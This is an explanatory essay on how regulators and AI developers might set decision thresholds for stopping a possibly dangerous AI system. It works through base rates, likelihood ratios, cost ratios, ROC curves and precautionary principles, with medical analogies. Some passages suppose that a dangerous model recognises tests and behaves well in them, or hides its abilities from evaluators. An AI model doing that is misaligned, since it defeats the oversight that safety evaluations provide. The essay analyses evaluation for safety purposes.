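# Decision thresholds for AI danger when a missed catastrophe costs far more than a false alarm

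## What decides when a warning sign about an AI system is worth acting on?

A decision threshold is the point at which evidence of danger becomes strong enough to act on. Doctors use one when they decide whether a suspicious scan warrants a biopsy. AI developers and regulators similarly have to decide whether to allow or stop a new AI system when a test result might point to danger or might mean nothing. Where they should set the threshold depends on how common dangerous systems are, how well the test distinguishes them from safe ones, and how much worse it is to allow a dangerous system than to stop a safe one. For AI, it may be vastly worse, which causes problems for the usual way of setting thresholds.

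In 2026, before releasing its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could replace the very specialised expertise that a well-funded team would need to design and use a new chemical or biological weapon. It ran automated tests, had experts and non-experts try to get such help from the model, and concluded that the model could not provide it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that this judgement depends mostly on the model's failures in the sessions with people, where its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance fell short. Those failures are reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that has the ability might also fail if the testers did not manage to bring it out.

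Earlier in the year, Anthropic had made the opposite decision and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. In the model's system card (the document that reports its test results), the company attributed this decision to a large increase in capabilities. It shared the model only with a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work.

### Two ways to be wrong

In a simplified case, the test yields a single number, higher numbers are stronger signs of danger, and the developer can only allow or stop the system. A system counts as dangerous here if it would cause a catastrophe once allowed, and as safe otherwise. The developer is right to stop a dangerous system or allow a safe one. The two possible errors are allowing a dangerous system, which is a missed catastrophe, and stopping a safe one, which is a false alarm.

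OpenAI's decision to delay releasing the language model GPT-2 in 2019 looks like a false alarm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos* (2026), writes that GPT-2 was harmless in hindsight but that the concern was highly reasonable at the time, because OpenAI did not know what it had. Both judgements can be right, because whether a stop was a false alarm depends on how the system turns out. Even a developer who weighs the evidence perfectly will raise some false alarms.

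The opposite error, missing a real danger, has never happened on the scale at issue here, so people can only reason about how it might. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists several routes: testers could leave out the relevant ability, find it but misread its significance, or get an accurate result that somebody overrides for other reasons. A well-chosen threshold doesn't prevent overriding, because it helps only a decision-maker who intends to follow the evidence.

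For a test of fixed quality, fewer missed cases mean more false alarms, and vice versa. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with mammograms. If doctors order further examinations whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and needlessly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they might catch 95 of the cancers but alarm 50 of the healthy women. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless scare.

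### Base rate, likelihood ratio, cost ratio

The base rate, π, is the probability that a system is dangerous before anybody sees the test result. In medicine it comes from counting patients, but there are no recorded catastrophic AI systems to count, so for AI it has to be a judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result points to danger. It is the probability of getting that result from a dangerous system, divided by the probability of getting it from a safe one. A ratio above 1 makes danger more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to draw out harmful behaviour. If an attack works on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, its success has a likelihood ratio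 of 9. If it worked on 90% of safe models too, the ratio would be 1, and its success would be no evidence of danger, however alarming the output looked.

The cost ratio, R, is the extra cost of a missed catastrophe divided by the extra cost of a false alarm. The extra cost of a missed catastrophe is the cost of allowing a dangerous system minus the cost of stopping it. The extra cost of a false alarm is the cost of stopping a safe system minus the cost of allowing it. R uses these differences because correct decisions have costs too. For example, a developer who rightly stops a dangerous system still loses what it spent building the system.

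### The rule

Let p be the probability of danger once the result is in, and count costs in units of one false alarm. Allowing the system then has an expected extra cost of p × R, and stopping it has an expected extra cost of 1 − p. Stopping is cheaper whenever p exceeds

p* = 1/(1 + R).

The developer should stop the system when the probability of danger exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much worse a missed catastrophe would be than a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

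The same rule also applies directly to the test result. The developer should stop the system if the likelihood ratio exceeds

(1 − π)/(πR).

The two forms always agree, because p is the base rate updated by the likelihood ratio. The second shows more clearly how the inputs trade off. R multiplies the odds of danger, π/(1 − π), so someone who thinks those odds are ten times higher needs the same evidence as someone who thinks a catastrophe would be ten times worse. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times worse than a needless delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. That regulator can approve the model only if the test result is at least 100 times as likely to come from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. With a base rate of 1% and the same R, almost any result that favours safety would be enough.

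These ideas predate AI. According to Swets and colleagues, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived the likelihood-ratio form in 1954 for detecting electronic signals, and the theory then spread to psychology and diagnostics. Pauker and Kassirer developed a version for physicians. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. B/H corresponds to R. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) applies the approach to AI governance, where a regulator may wrongly block an innovation or wrongly let it spread.

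One can also run the formula backwards to find the R that a person's behaviour implies. A man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below, treats a missed cancer as four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains. According to *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, many physicians say they would start anticoagulants on as little as a 5 to 10% chance of a clot in the lungs if the patient could not have the definitive test, which implies an R between 9 and 19. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* makes the same conversion at 5%, counting an untreated disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

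Djulbegovic and colleagues report, though, that clinicians have not used the model widely, because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. One explanation they suggest is that people often do not minimise expected loss. So the formula shows what a decision-maker ought to do, given certain assumptions, but it is a poor guide to how people actually decide.

Choosing an R is also unavoidable, at least implicitly. The philosopher of science Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how high a probability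 the Manhattan Project scientists had required that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the problem in those terms.

AI companies make this kind of choice whenever they announce that a model has or has not crossed a danger threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research ability, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". How much confidence is enough to rule it out depends on R. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that, the year before, the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against weapons misuse and model theft before determining that the model needed them. That policy makes sense if a needless safeguard does much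 less harm than a missing one.

### A worked example

To illustrate the rule, suppose that one new system in a hundred is dangerous, so π = 1%. This figure keeps the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate. Scores from safe systems follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Scores from dangerous systems follow a curve of the same shape centred on 2. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is the discriminability, d′. Here d′ = 2, which makes the test decent, but the two curves still overlap a good deal.

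With curves of equal width, Kaivanto's formula for the cutoff score above which the regulator should stop the system comes to

cutoff = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − π)/(πR)].

Kaivanto assumes equal widths purely for mathematical convenience, and real test scores need not oblige. Now set R = 99. The quantity in square brackets is 99/99, its logarithm is 0, and the cutoff is 1, halfway between the curves. At this cost ratio the rarity of danger and its extra cost cancel exactly. About 16% of dangerous systems score below the cutoff and get through, and about 16% of safe systems score above it and get stopped. For 10,000 systems:

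| | Stopped (score above 1) | Allowed (score below 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous systems | 84 | 16 missed catastrophes |
| 9,900 safe systems | 1,571 false alarms | 8,329 |

Of the 1,655 systems that the regulator stops, only 84 are dangerous, or about one in twenty. A developer who says its stopped system is safe is therefore probably correct, but the regulator is still justified in stopping it. For example, a score of 2, which is typical of a dangerous system, has a likelihood ratio of about 7.4 and raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 7%. A system with that score is probably safe, but its probability of danger is seven times the threshold for stopping it.

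With the test, the 16 missed catastrophes and 1,571 false alarms add up to a loss of about 3,140, where one false alarm counts as 1. The loss would be 9,900 if the regulator either allowed every system or stopped every system. If R were 1 instead of 99, the cutoff would rise to about 3.3, and the regulator would catch only 10 of the 100 dangerous systems while stopping about 5 safe ones.

A table with 16 catastrophes is odd if the catastrophe is human extinction, which can happen only once. Swets and colleagues recommend the rule because it gives the best total over many decisions, and a clinic does make many decisions. After extinction, nobody is left to make the next one. A regulator who uses the rule in that case has to accept expected cost as a guide to a single choice, which is a stronger assumption than the medical examples need.

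### Why the cost ratio might have no ceiling

Many people who worry about advanced AI think R is far above 99 because they fear extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Kaivanto puts the subjugation of humanity by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, at one extreme of what the public imagines. On the simplest accounting, a false alarm means a delay and some lost revenue. A regulator who wrongly stops a safe system can also test it again next year with better methods and approve it, but one who wrongly allows a catastrophic system loses the chance to decide again. Kaivanto argues that the value of that lost chance belongs in the cost of a missed catastrophe, which raises R further.

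R can easily become enormous. If a false alarm did as much harm as a thousand deaths, and the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, R would be eight million, and the rule would require the regulator to stop any system with more than about a one in eight million chance of being dangerous. Also counting the generations who would never be born makes R much larger, and it is hard to say where the counting should end. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 study of how regulators and companies might set such limits, looked at aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries and found no good general guidance on how to define a threshold. It leaves regulators and companies to decide how to weigh harms against benefits.

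As R grows, p* shrinks towards zero and the cutoff score keeps falling. In the worked example, every score, however low, leaves some chance of danger, so for any score there is an R large enough to make stopping the choice with the lower expected loss. If R has no upper limit, following the rule seems to mean stopping everything, whatever the tests show. Some environmentalists have defended something close to this blanket prohibition on other grounds. Kaivanto quotes a 2002 version of the precautionary principle under which society prevents a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur", and notes that, read literally, this requires 100% certainty, which is more than any criminal court requires.

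There are several possible ways out. Evidence of safety might be strong enough to bring the estimated probability of catastrophe below even a very low threshold. The regulator could use a bounded loss function, so that no outcome counts for more than a fixed amount, set a specific cap on the loss assigned to a catastrophe, or ignore probabilities below some tiny level. Counting more of the harm a false alarm can do might lower R. That harm could include the lives and income lost when a useful system never arrives, or the chance that prohibition itself leads to catastrophe. The regulator might also respond to weak signs with something milder than a ban.

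## What happens to the threshold as a missed catastrophe grows costlier?

The worked example can answer this if R rises while everything else stays as it was. With a base rate of 1% and d′ = 2, the formula for the cutoff reduces to

cutoff = 1 + ½ ln(99/R).

At R = 10,000 the logarithm is about −4.6, so the cutoff falls from 1 to about −1.3. A typical safe system scores 0, which is above the cutoff, so the regulator stops it and allows only systems that look unusually safe.

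| R | p* | Cutoff | False-alarm rate (safe systems stopped) | Miss rate (dangerous systems allowed) | Expected loss per 10,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 in 100 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 3,141 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −1.31 | 90% | 0.05% | 9,425 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | −3.61 | 99.98% | 1 in 100 million | 9,899.5 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | −7.06 | all but about 1 in a trillion | about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ | just under 9,900 |

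The cutoff falls with the logarithm of R, so each tenfold rise in R lowers it by the same 1.15 points. Because bell curves thin out fast, a shift of that size can change the false-alarm rate a lot. The first tenfold rise, from 99 to 990, takes it from 16% to 56%. At R = 8 million, the earlier figure for a catastrophe that kills everyone alive, the regulator would clear about one safe system in 600,000.

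The last column counts losses in units of one false alarm. Stopping all 10,000 systems without testing loses 9,900 at every R, because a ban misses no catastrophes and so R doesn't affect the total. Testing reduces that loss by about 6,760 at R = 99, 475 at R = 10,000, and half of one false alarm at R = 1 million. So a regulator who had to pay for the tests would give up testing at a much lower R than the one at which the rule requires a ban. At R = 1 million, testing is worthwhile only if testing all 10,000 systems costs less than half the loss from one needless stop.

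The physician Randolph Nesse uses the same arithmetic to explain why healthy bodies so often panic, cough and vomit without need. In an example from *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018), an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing costs 100 calories and a lion attack costs 10,000, so the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%, which again corresponds to R = 99. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms and still normal. Strictly, the 99% figure applies only to noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more often lions, so the share of false alarms among all flights is lower. In the worked example, about 95% of the stops at R = 99 are false alarms. That share climbs to 99% as R grows, because a regulator who stops nearly everything stops safe and dangerous systems in the proportions in which they arrive, and a stop then no longer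 indicates whether a system is dangerous.

All this assumes a base rate of 1%. For someone who thought only one system in a million was dangerous, the cutoff would return to 1 when R reached a million. Kaivanto calls base rates unusually powerful levers on the cutoff, and a small enough base rate can outweigh any given R. But both enter the formula through the same logarithm, so a large enough R can also offset any given base rate above zero.

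A better test postpones the slide by a great deal. The regulator stops half of all safe systems once the cutoff reaches 0, which happens at

R = 99 × e^(d′²/2).

In the worked example, where d′ = 2, that cost ratio is about 730. It rises to about 295,000 with d′ = 4 and about 6.5 billion with d′ = 6. In theory, then, a good enough test could keep the rule useful at enormous cost ratios. But with d′ = 6, a dangerous system would score as low as the average safe one only about once in a billion tests, and it is hard to see how anybody could confirm that rate with no catastrophic AI systems on record to test.

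### When even the best result means "stop"

In the worked example, the rule never quite becomes a ban. The likelihood ratio of a score x is e^(2x−2), which shrinks towards zero as x falls, so for any R there is a score low enough to clear a system. At R = 1 billion, a score of −8 would be low enough, though almost no system will ever score that low.

Many tests have a best possible result, and then the rule does become a ban, at a finite R. Call the likelihood ratio of the most reassuring result m. If even m exceeds the rule's threshold of (1 − π)/(πR), every result leads to a stop. Rearranged, the regulator stops everything once

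R > (1 − π)/(πm).

If safe systems pass a test 90% of the time and dangerous systems pass it 10% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. With a base rate of 1%, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 1 in 100 to 1 in 892, the lowest this test can bring it. When R exceeds 99 × 9 = 891, p* is below 1 in 892, so the regulator should stop the system even though it passed.

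A fail has a likelihood ratio of 9, so the regulator should also allow systems that fail when R is below 11. The test can therefore affect the decision only when R is between 11 and 891. Within that range, testing 10,000 systems and following the results gives a total loss of 990 + 10R, which reaches the 9,900 loss from a ban at R = 891. For a pass to change the decision at R = 1 million, dangerous systems would have to pass less than one ten-thousandth as often as safe ones. Repeating the test might achieve that, unless the same flaw causes errors in every repetition.

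Physicians have known this limit for decades. Pauker and Kassirer also defined a test-treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat without waiting for a test. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that above this threshold, even a negative result would leave the probability of disease high enough to justify treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the threshold, which is the condition above solved for the base rate instead of for R.

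De Rooij and colleagues also report a study in which Boyles and colleagues showed clinicians imaginary patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, varied the probability of tuberculosis, and asked whether they would test, treat or do neither. For an unstable hospital patient whose possible infection lay outside the brain, the clinicians' answers implied treating above a 3.4% chance of disease, which corresponds to an R of about 28. Given the accuracy of the standard rapid test, they should treat such a patient despite a negative result if the chance of disease before the test was above 23%. For unstable patients with possible tuberculous meningitis, both thresholds were 0%, meaning the clinicians would treat all of them whatever a test showed. This is the medical counterpart of blanket prohibition, and it seems reasonable when the patient may be dying and the treatment is ordinary medicine.

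Doctors generally do not lower their treatment thresholds as far as the calculations suggest. For tuberculosis of the lungs, the calculated threshold is about a 2 to 3% probability of disease, but most physicians say they would not treat below 20 to 50%. One explanation that de Rooij and colleagues suggest is that doctors give more weight to a death they cause by needless treatment than to one they fail to prevent.

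Scan data in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (Sacchetto and Gasparini, 2018) illustrate the limit. Radiologists sorted 109 patients into five grades, and a more reliable method settled who had the disease. The least suspicious grade held 36 patients, 3 of whom had the disease. Treating all 36 would produce 33 false alarms, and treating none would miss 3 cases. If a missed case is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm, the doctors should treat all 36, and since every other grade was more suspicious, they should treat all 109 patients.

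A finely graded score also doesn't guarantee that some results will be reassuring enough. Sacchetto and Gasparini construct a test that can return any number between 0 and 3 but has only three likelihood ratios, of which the lowest is 1/6. At a base rate of 1%, a regulator using this test should stop every system, whatever its score, if a missed catastrophe costs more than 594 times as much as a false alarm (R > 594).

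High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that a test is useful either. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* (Al-Labadi, Evans and Liang, 2022) describes a test that reaches 0.99 on this measure. When 1% of patients are sick and the two errors are equally bad, the best policy is still to call everybody healthy, whatever their test results. The result that most strongly indicates disease has a likelihood ratio of 99, so a patient with that result is only as likely to be sick as healthy.

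Swapping the roles of sick and healthy turns this into a danger test with the same accuracy of 0.99, whose most reassuring result has a likelihood ratio of 1/99. At a base rate of 1%, even that result leads to a ban whenever R is above 9,801. The worked example's test scores only 0.92 on the same measure, but it still clears about one safe system in ten at R = 10,000. At extreme cost ratios, a test's usefulness depends on how reassuring its best results can be, which a summary of overall accuracy can hide.

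### The same limit on the ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve has one point for each possible cutoff, with the share of safe systems that the regulator stops on the horizontal axis and the share of dangerous systems that it stops on the vertical axis. The curve runs from the bottom-left corner, where the regulator stops nothing, to the top-right corner, where it stops everything. In the worked example, the best point at R = 99 is where the regulator stops 16% of safe systems and 84% of dangerous ones. At R = 10,000, the best point is where it stops 90% of safe systems and 99.95% of dangerous ones.

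*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) shows that the slope of the curve at any cutoff equals the likelihood ratio there. Points with the same expected loss lie on straight lines with slope (1 − π)/(πR), and lines nearer the top left mean smaller losses. The regulator's expected loss is therefore smallest where the curve just touches the line nearest the top left that it can reach. As R rises, these lines flatten. With π = 0.01, their slope falls from 1 at R = 99 to about 0.01 at R = 10,000, and the touching point moves towards the top-right corner.

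Whether the best operating point ever reaches the top-right corner depends on the last stretch of the ROC curve. If the curve levels off completely as it nears the corner, as in the worked example, some point before the corner always has the same slope as the line, so the best point never reaches the corner. If the curve is still climbing at slope m when it reaches the corner, any line flatter than m touches it only there. The pass/fail test's ROC curve has two straight pieces, and the second has slope 1/9, so the corner is the best point whenever the line's slope is below 1/9.

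### A regulator's red light

Kaivanto builds his 2025 account of AI regulation on this picture. His regulator minimises expected loss by setting the cutoff where the likelihood ratio equals (1 − π)/(πR), which is the likelihood-ratio form of the rule.

He then uses the two corners of the ROC plot to explain when a regulator should act at once instead of waiting for better science. If the best cutoff is minus infinity, every possible score leads to a stop, so there is no point in waiting for a test that cannot change the decision. He calls this a red light. If the best cutoff is plus infinity, every score leads to approval, which is a green light. Between the corners, he says the regulator should wait and monitor.

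Kaivanto argues that the red-light corner is exactly optimal only if the lines of equal cost are horizontal. This requires either that stopping a safe system has no extra cost or that allowing a dangerous one has an infinite extra cost. He rules out infinite costs because they conflict with standard decision theory. So with finite costs and a test that can distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones at all, his regulator can get as close to the corner as you like but never reaches it.

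He therefore introduces a tolerance, ε, which is the largest chance the regulator will accept that a test run today would return a score below the cutoff and so clear the system. If the actual chance is smaller than ε, the regulator can give a red light without further delay. On the ROC plot, a point is close enough to the top-right corner if it lies within √2 × ε of it. He illustrates this with a radius of 0.004, which makes ε about 0.0028. The worked example enters that region when R passes about 147,000, and the regulator then clears 4 safe systems in every thousand.

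Kaivanto's derivation is slightly loose. A regulator who clears at most a share ε of safe systems must be inside the region, but a regulator inside the region can clear a share of up to 1.41 times ε. When danger is rare, nearly all systems are safe, so the chance of a clearing score can exceed the tolerance. Holding strictly to ε changes the figure to about 184,000. The choice of ε matters much more than this correction. With a tolerance of one in a million, the red light comes only at an R of about 10 million. Kaivanto leaves the choice to the regulator and concedes that interest groups will fight over it.

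The weaker the test, the sooner the regulator reaches a corner as R rises. At R = 10,000, the regulator in the worked example would stop 99.998% of safe systems if d′ = 1, compared with 90% if d′ = 2. At d′ = 0, the test cannot tell safe systems from dangerous ones, so every result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the ROC curve is the straight diagonal between the corners. The regulator should then stop everything if πR is greater than 1 − π, and allow everything if it is smaller. This is the condition for an automatic ban with m = 1, and at a base rate of 1% the regulator switches at R = 99.

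Kaivanto uses this case to explain political polarisation. People who do not trust the scientists treat d′ as zero, however well the tests actually work, so small differences in how they weigh the errors produce opposite demands. Suppose one person puts R at 90 and another at 110. If both trust the worked example's test, their cutoffs are 1.05 and 0.95, and they will agree about nearly every system. If neither trusts it, one will want to allow every system and the other to stop them all.

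### When the two curves differ in width

Kaivanto's logarithmic formula for the cutoff and his claim that finite costs never reach the corner both depend on his assumption that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. His optimality condition and the case of d′ = 0 do not. His more general assumption, that the ROC curve always rises and always bends downwards, is not enough to support the claim. The danger test with an accuracy of 0.99 has such a curve and still produces a ban at R = 9,801, because the curve is still climbing when it reaches the corner. Equal-width bell curves rule this out because their ROC curve goes flat at the end.

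If dangerous systems' scores are more spread out than safe ones', very low scores stop being reassuring. Far enough down, they come more often from the wide curve than from the narrow one. For AI this is not far-fetched, since a dangerous system might score unusually low because the testers failed to bring out its abilities, or because it hid them. Al-Labadi and colleagues work out when a finite best cutoff exists for two bell curves of unequal width. They count both errors equally, so one has to fold R into the base rate before using their condition. With that done, and with the worked example's centres and base rate, it gives these limits:

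| Standard deviation of dangerous systems' scores (safe = 1) | Most reassuring score | Its likelihood ratio | Ban at every R above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none; lower is always better | no minimum | never |
| 1.1 | −9.5 | about 1/15,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1.5 | −1.6 | about 1/7.4 | 736 |
| 2 | −0.7 | about 1/3.9 | 386 |

A 10% difference in width changes "never" to a definite figure, and a 50% difference lowers that figure below the crude pass/fail test's 891.

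Unequal widths also mean that a single cutoff is no longer best, because the likelihood ratio falls and then rises again as scores go down. Sacchetto and Gasparini show that the best rule then depends on both the score and its square. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and R = 500, the regulator should allow only systems that score between about −2.8 and −0.4, and should stop anything lower as suspiciously good. This window narrows as R rises, and closes at −1.6 when R reaches 736. A regulator who uses a single cutoff should switch to a total ban at a slightly lower R, about 690.

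If dangerous systems' scores are less spread out than safe ones', low scores are even more reassuring than in the worked example, and no finite R makes it best to ban every system. If the dangerous systems' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the regulator at R = 1 million would stop 59% of safe systems, compared with 99.98% in the worked example. With this kind of spread, however, the best policy can be to stop no systems at all. In a medical example from Al-Labadi and colleagues, healthy patients' scores centre on 1 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and sick patients' scores centre on 2 with a standard deviation of 1. If the two errors are equally bad and no more than about 31% of patients are sick, the best policy is to treat nobody.

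A moderate difference in width makes the ROC curve of a single-cutoff test dip below the diagonal near one corner, where the test does worse than chance. In ordinary use, statisticians can often ignore this. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* gives a rule of thumb from Hillis and Berbaum that the dip is noticeable if the difference between the two means, divided by the difference between the two standard deviations, is smaller than 2 in size. Many studies have values of around 4. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the worked example also comes to 4, and its curve dips below the diagonal only after the regulator has stopped 99.997% of safe systems, which is too close to the corner to see on a graph. But a high cost ratio pushes the regulator towards that corner, so a difference in width that is harmless for most diagnostic tests can determine whether any AI system gets approved.

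### Weak and strong precaution

Kaivanto distinguishes three versions of the precautionary principle and aims to show that one of them follows from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. The weak version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. The strong version comes from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin. It doesn't mention cost, also covers threats that are neither serious nor irreversible, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The super-strong version, from 2002, in effect requires proof of safety.

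He places the weak version near the red-light corner. The costs are finite, people can trade them off against each other, and the regulator acts under uncertainty because waiting is not worth it. A weak "innovation principle", which asks regulators to count the full cost of blocking a useful technology, fits near the green-light corner in the same way, so a single regulator can follow both. In his view, the stronger versions express protected values, which people refuse to trade for anything. Holding such a value amounts to making R infinite, which violates decision theory's assumption that a small enough chance of a very bad outcome can be worth accepting for something good.

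This sorts the principles by their reasoning, but different principles can still lead to the same policy. In the worked example, a regulator with a finite R of one billion clears about one safe system in a trillion. With the pass/fail test, a regulator with an R of only 892 clears none. Neither regulator has a protected value, and both could cite the Rio Declaration.

Because the weak principle refers to cost-effective measures, Kaivanto adds a safeguard that any proposed intervention must also show a net social benefit. But in both examples a ban would meet this requirement, since it beats allowing everything at any R above 99. In practice, a regulator with a finite R can still change course, because a better test, a lower base rate or a smaller estimate of the damage could each bring the best point back from the corner. A regulator with an infinite R would keep stopping every system as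 long as any chance of catastrophe remained.

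## Can evidence of safety be strong enough when the stakes are extreme?

One pass on the pass/fail test cannot clear any system once R exceeds 891, but several passes might. Suppose the results are independent, so that a dangerous system that has passed one test is no likelier to pass the next. Each pass then divides the odds of danger by nine. With a base rate of 1%, those odds start at 1 to 99, and after n passes they are 1 to 99 × 9ⁿ. The regulator can allow the system once

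99 × 9ⁿ > R.

Because n is an exponent, the number of passes needed grows only with the logarithm of R, so each tenfold rise in R requires about one more pass.

| R | Independent passes needed | Chance that a safe system passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 59% |
| 1 billion | 8 | 43% |
| 1 trillion | 11 | 31% |

The regulator can do better than the last column suggests, because it doesn't have to require an unbroken run of passes. Each fail cancels out one pass, so only the difference between the two counts matters. At R = 1 million, the regulator could keep testing until passes outnumber fails by five. A safe system would reach that lead after about six tests on average, and only about one dangerous system in 59,000 would ever reach it. Ordinary tests could then provide enough evidence even when the stakes are extreme, and the regulator would not be pushed towards a ban. All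 of this requires the tests to be independent.

### When every test can fail for the same reason

Suppose that 1% of dangerous systems would pass every test for the same reason, perhaps because every test leaves out the same ability or because the system recognises tests and behaves well in them. Any run of passes then has a likelihood ratio of at least 1/100, because at least one dangerous system in a hundred would produce it. At a base rate of 1%, the probability of danger can never fall below about 1 in 9,900, so no number of passes is enough to clear the system once R exceeds 9,900.

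With a 1% base rate, the chance of a shared failure has to be below 99/R, which is about 1 in 10,000 at R = 1 million and 1 in 10 million at R = 1 billion. Adding tests is easy compared with showing that the chance is that low.

The limit for this test is even lower. Safe systems fail it 10% of the time, so they rarely produce a long perfect record, while a system with the shared flaw always does. The likelihood ratio reaches its minimum of about 1/66 after three passes, which is enough only for R up to about 6,600, and it rises with each further pass. After 44 straight passes, the system looks more dangerous than it did before testing.

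*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works through the same effect in police line-ups. It uses rates from earlier experiments, in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. It also assumes that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, confidence in guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses, never reaches 95%, and falls with each further witness who agrees. The paper points out that under ancient Jewish law, a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant it unanimously condemned, which makes statistical sense if unanimity suggests that something has gone wrong with the trial.

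By the same logic, a system with six passes and one fail could be allowed at R = 1 million, although no perfect record would be enough, because the fail rules out the shared flaw. This works only if systems with the flaw always pass. If they fail as often as safe systems do, no mixture of passes and fails can get past the limit of 9,900.

An example from cryptography suggests that a better way to lower the limit is to reduce the shared cause of error directly. Software often checks whether a number is prime with a test that catches a non-prime at least 75% of the time, and repeats it until the theoretical chance of error is 1 in 2¹²⁸. Gunn and colleagues calculate that a stray memory error has about a 2.6 in 10 trillion chance of disabling the check within a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the theoretical figure. Further repetitions don't reduce this risk, but memory that detects and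 corrects its own errors does.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Safety evidence often takes the form of an argument, and an argument can fail as a whole. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. What its writers have estimated, they argue, is the probability of catastrophe if their own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The probability that a decision-maker needs is

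P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe still has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second product is then one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation by far would be a flaw in the report's argument. Even if a report concludes that the catastrophe is impossible, only P(X | A) becomes zero, and the second product stays the same.

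The total probability cannot fall below that second product. In the example, making the argument's own estimate a thousand times smaller would lower the total by less than a thousandth. When R is above about a million, p* is therefore lower than any probability this argument can establish, and the regulator should stop the system whatever figure the report contains.

When an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the possibility that the argument is flawed raises the overall estimate, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that with ordinary estimates a flawed argument might instead have overstated the danger, and if the argument had found disaster nearly certain, doubt about it would lower the estimate.

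P(X | not A) matters as much as the chance of a flaw, and it is harder to estimate. For an AI system, a natural choice is the base rate, since a regulator whose safety argument fails knows only what they knew before it. With a base rate of 1% and a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the probability of catastrophe can't be put below about 1 in 100,000. At R = 8 million, which came from counting everyone now alive, the chance of a flaw would have to be below about 1 in 80,000 to meet the threshold.

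### How often are careful arguments wrong?

Ord and colleagues first look at how often journals retract papers. About 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers in one large database had been retracted, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. They treat this estimate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

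They also break an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

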